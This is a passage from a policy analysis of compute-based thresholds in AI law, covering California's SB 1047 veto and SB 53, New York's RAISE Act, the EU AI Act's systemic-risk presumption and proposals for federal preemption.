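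Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a newsletter article written soon after o1 appeared, raises another objection. It argues that developers may learn to train one model across many sites, which would make large runs harder for anyone else to detect. This would have weakened SB 1047's rules for cluster operators, since each operator might have seen only a small part of the run, though the developer would still know how much compute it had used in total.

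This premise holds up best of the four. Its problems are mostly in the drafting, and a legislature or agency could have solved them by specifying what to count.

### Spending and the ability to comply

Heim and Koessler also value compute because it tracks cost. In 2024 they estimated that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million and 10^25 about $7 million, optimistically assuming that an H100 rents for $1.80 an hour. A developer that can spend $70 million on one training run can also afford a safety team.

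They expected this advantage to fade, because the amount of computation a dollar buys had been doubling about every 2.1 years. A compute threshold alone would gradually cover smaller companies. SB 1047's dollar test prevented that by exempting models once they became cheap enough to train, however capable they were, so the premise about spending conflicted with the premise about capability.

The dollar test was also an indirect measure of what a company could afford, because it was based on the cost of training one model rather than on the developer's finances. A university that trained a model with $110 million of donated computing would have been covered if it was private, while one of the world's richest companies would have been exempt if it trained a model with $90 million of computing.

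### The veto message

In his veto message, Governor Newsom objected more to the bill's definition of covered models than to its goal. He said the central question was whether to regulate models by the cost and number of computations or to evaluate "the system's actual risks regardless of these factors", and he gave three main reasons against using cost and computation.

Newsom wrote that a bill limited to the largest and most expensive models could give people "a false sense of security" about the control of AI. He warned that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous than the models targeted by SB 1047". He also objected that the bill did not take into account whether a system was used in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, but applied strict standards to even the most basic functions if a large system performed them.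 He added that the approach was not based on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", and that any such framework had to keep pace with the technology.

#### Smaller, specialised models

Biological models provide the best examples for Newsom's argument. SB 1047 left out the lower threshold of 10^23 operations that Biden's order had set for them. According to Hooker, the model xTrimoPGLM exceeded that threshold about sixfold. That is only 0.6 percent of 10^26 operations, and at $1 per 10^18 operations the training would have cost about $600,000, so the model would have fallen far below SB 1047's thresholds for compute and cost.

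The same example shows how hard it is to improve the test by lowering the threshold. Hooker thought the models above 10^23 posed no clearly greater risk than earlier ones, and that a developer could escape the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the total. Heim and Koessler noted that specialised biological tools need about a hundred times less compute than general models, so a threshold low enough to catch them would cover many developers. They were unsure whether compute predicts danger in biology at all.

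The omission was a reason to add something to SB 1047, perhaps a separate rule for biological models, but less clearly a reason to have no rule for large general models. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz objected strongly to this passage. Newsom also worried about holding back innovation, and a bill that covered smaller models would have burdened many more companies.

The worry about false security is more persuasive when it concerns what happens over time. A legislature that passes a law about the largest models may think it has dealt with the problem while the same abilities spread to models the law does not cover.

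#### How people use a model

Rules about how a model is used, which Newsom preferred, suit many harms. A biased model does more damage when it screens job applicants than when it suggests recipes, and a rule for hiring software can cover it whatever its size. Heim and Koessler agree that such risks call for rules about applications.

Regulating how models are used suits critical harms much less well. Someone who wants to build a chemical weapon will not register as a high-risk user. Mowshowitz argued that once a developer has built an unsafe system, nobody can enforce limits on what users do with it, let alone on what the system does. Wiener told KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, that people were already attempting such harms, and that the question was whether large models would make it easier to shut down the electric grid or build a chemical weapon.

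The complaint about basic functions has a similar weakness. The same model can summarise emails for one customer and help another attack a computer network. SB 1047 put its duties on the developer because only the developer deals with the model before anyone has chosen a use for it.

#### Evidence

Newsom's demand for an empirical basis was fair, since neither Biden's order nor the bill justified its compute threshold with experiments. But he also wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. Acting early means acting on incomplete evidence, and the bill's testing duties would have produced some of the missing evidence. The bill also tried to keep pace with the technology by allowing the compute threshold to be revised from 2027, although the fixed dollar test would have limited that power.

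### Capability, use and company size as alternatives

Capability tests come closest to measuring the dangers that SB 1047 was meant to prevent. A regulator could, for example, impose duties only if a model gives a novice serious help with a biological weapon. But developers can run these tests only on a model that exists, which would have been too late for the duties that SB 1047 imposed before training. Good tests are also expensive, and they may miss some of a model's abilities. The legislature had already tried a definition based on predicted performance and dropped it.

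Heim and Koessler therefore use compute first and capability tests afterwards. If the tests find little danger, the developer can stop taking the precautions. SB 1047 followed the first half of this plan by requiring developers to test their covered models, and what counted as reasonable care depended partly on the risk. But the legislature had removed the exemption for models that a developer could show to be safe, so under the final bill even the developer of a harmless model had to hire an auditor every year. By Heim and Koessler's argument, compute is too crude a measure to be the only basis for that requirement.

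Hooker proposed replacing the fixed number with a dynamic threshold. Regulators would combine compute, benchmark results and other indicators into an index and examine the top 5 to 10 percent of each year's models, perhaps with separate rankings for different kinds of model. The workload would be predictable, since regulators would examine 10 to 20 models if developers released 200 in a year. The European Union similarly sets its poverty-risk line at 60 percent of median income, so the line moves with incomes.

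But nobody can know a model's rank until the other models exist. A developer could have relied on last year's results only for the compute part of the index, because its own model would have no benchmark results yet. A ranking also has no fixed connection with danger, since it selects 10 models out of 200 however many are dangerous.

Company size is the easiest measure to check, because large companies publish their revenue or at least report it to tax authorities. But size has almost nothing to do with what a model can do, so it works only in combination with another test, which is the approach California took next.

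### California's SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. The text in the AI law database AGORA (*California SB 53*, 2025) keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but has no training-cost test. The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", defined as one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

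The new definitions settle several questions that SB 1047 left open:

- **General models only:** a "frontier model" has to be a foundation model, which means that its developer trained it on broad data and designed it for general output, and that it can be adapted to many tasks. A chess program could not qualify.
- **Later training counts:** the total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. If a company releases a model after 8×10^25 operations and adds 3×10^25 six months later, it now has a frontier model.
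- **Plans count:** a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model with the intention of using enough compute.

Synthetic data is still missing from the list. The wording also doesn't settle the two-company case from the section on fine-tuning. If company A trains a model with 9×10^25 operations and company B adds 3×10^25, the resulting model probably exceeds the threshold. But a frontier developer is someone who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power, and neither company has. The same words seem to exclude a company that spends $40 million fine-tuning somebody else's frontier model. SB 1047 would have made that company a developer, but SB 53 has no separate fine-tuning threshold.

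Newsom thus signed a law, SB 53, that used the same operation count his veto message had criticised but imposed very different duties. All frontier developers must publish basic information about a new model and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Large ones must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which defines the capability levels that would worry them and explains how they test for those levels. SB 53 has nothing like SB 1047's shutdown duty, yearly audit or ban on unreasonably risky releases.

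This is close to the first filter that Heim and Koessler recommended. They argued that cruder measures should trigger lighter duties, which explains why the same threshold could be acceptable in one bill and not in the other. Politics matters too. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed Anthropic among SB 53's supporters. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the strictest state bills had failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law.

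The revenue test is more stable than the training-cost test because it doesn't depend on chip rental prices. But it can miss a well-funded company with low revenue. A startup that raised $5 billion from investors, had $100 million in revenue and spent $1 billion on training would have only the lighter duties.

The legislature acknowledged Newsom's point about smaller models in the law's findings, where it wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose significant catastrophic risk in future and require more legislation. But in its yearly review, first due by 1 January 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend definitions that apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". If the frontier moved to 10^28 operations, the legislature would have to decide between raising the threshold, which that instruction would favour,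 and keeping the lower one because of the risk it described in the findings.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature first passed a bill much closer to SB 1047. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million. It resolved two uncertainties about cost by counting only the final training run and using average "published" market prices in the United States. The model in the earlier section that cost $98 million at the price of completed rentals and $126 million at advertised prices would have exceeded the $100 million threshold.

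Under the New York bill, a model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if its own compute cost exceeded $5 million. Another version printed by the State Senate had the same clause without the minimum. At $1 per 10^18 operations, the student model trained with 6×10^24 operations would have cost $6 million, so the bill would have covered it.

The clause reached fewer companies than it seems to. The duties fell only on a "large developer", defined as one that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A company that distilled its own $110 million model already met that condition, but an outsider that spent $6 million imitating the same model did not, so it would have had a frontier model and no duties. The bill therefore stopped large developers from avoiding their duties by distilling their own models, but it did not stop abilities from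 spreading to new companies.

It handled the sale of a model better than SB 1047 had. If a developer transferred all its intellectual property rights in a frontier model, the buyer took over the duties.

New York removed most of this before it took effect. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes, and signed the amendment containing them on 27 March 2026. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the definitions with SB 53's almost word for word. It removed the cost test, the distillation clause and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and it cut the largest penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

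The revised act takes effect on 1 January 2027. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will report every year from 2028 and may recommend changes to the law. It can also write rules to implement the act and consider extra reporting requirements, but the act does not expressly allow it to change the 10^26 threshold.

### The European presumption

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American number. Heim and Koessler explain that a model poses such a risk under the act if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A provider can try to show that its model does not, despite exceeding the threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on its parameters, training data, number of users and other criteria.

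The exceptions partly address Newsom's objection, because they can bring a small general-purpose model with unusual abilities under the rules and exempt a large harmless one. However, they leave developers with less certainty, because designation depends on the Commission's judgement. This part of the act does not cover specialised models that are not general-purpose.

The Commission can also amend the threshold by regulation, for example in response to more efficient training. It could lower the number without being constrained by a dollar test, as California's agency would have been under SB 1047. It is more likely to face pressure to raise it, since Kumar and Manning forecast 165 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, about twice as many as above 10^26.

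The following hypothetical cases show how differently the laws select models. The first three are general-purpose:

| Model and developer | SB 1047 | First RAISE Act | SB 53 and revised RAISE Act | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×10^26 operations costing $200 million; revenue $100 million | Covered | Covered | Lighter duties | Presumed systemic risk |
| 1.1×10^26 operations costing $80 million; revenue $50 billion | Not covered | Not covered | Full duties | Presumed systemic risk |
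| 5×10^25 operations costing $50 million; revenue $50 billion | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Presumed systemic risk |
| General-purpose student that a large developer distils from its own frontier model: 6×10^24 operations of training, costing $6 million, and 2×10^25 to generate private data | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Presumed systemic risk |
| Specialised biological model, 6×10^23 operations | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Outside these rules |

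The European result for the student model depends on the Commission's guidelines, which count the operations used to produce private training data. None of the laws covers the specialised biological model, the kind of model Newsom warned about in his veto message.

### Federal preemption

Congress could replace the state definitions by passing a federal law that preempts, or overrides, state laws on the same subject. President Trump called for a single federal standard in November 2025 and issued an executive order a month later (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). The order directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstructed a "minimally burdensome" national policy. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) named the California and New York laws as possible prime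 targets. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the agencies would have to persuade a court.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The bill would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that its rules for frontier models closely follow SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, which was then awaiting the governor's signature. Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but that as written it would do more harm than good because it would displace so many state laws.

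SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to align its recommendations with any definition that Congress or a federal agency adopts, as far as the purposes of the state law allow.
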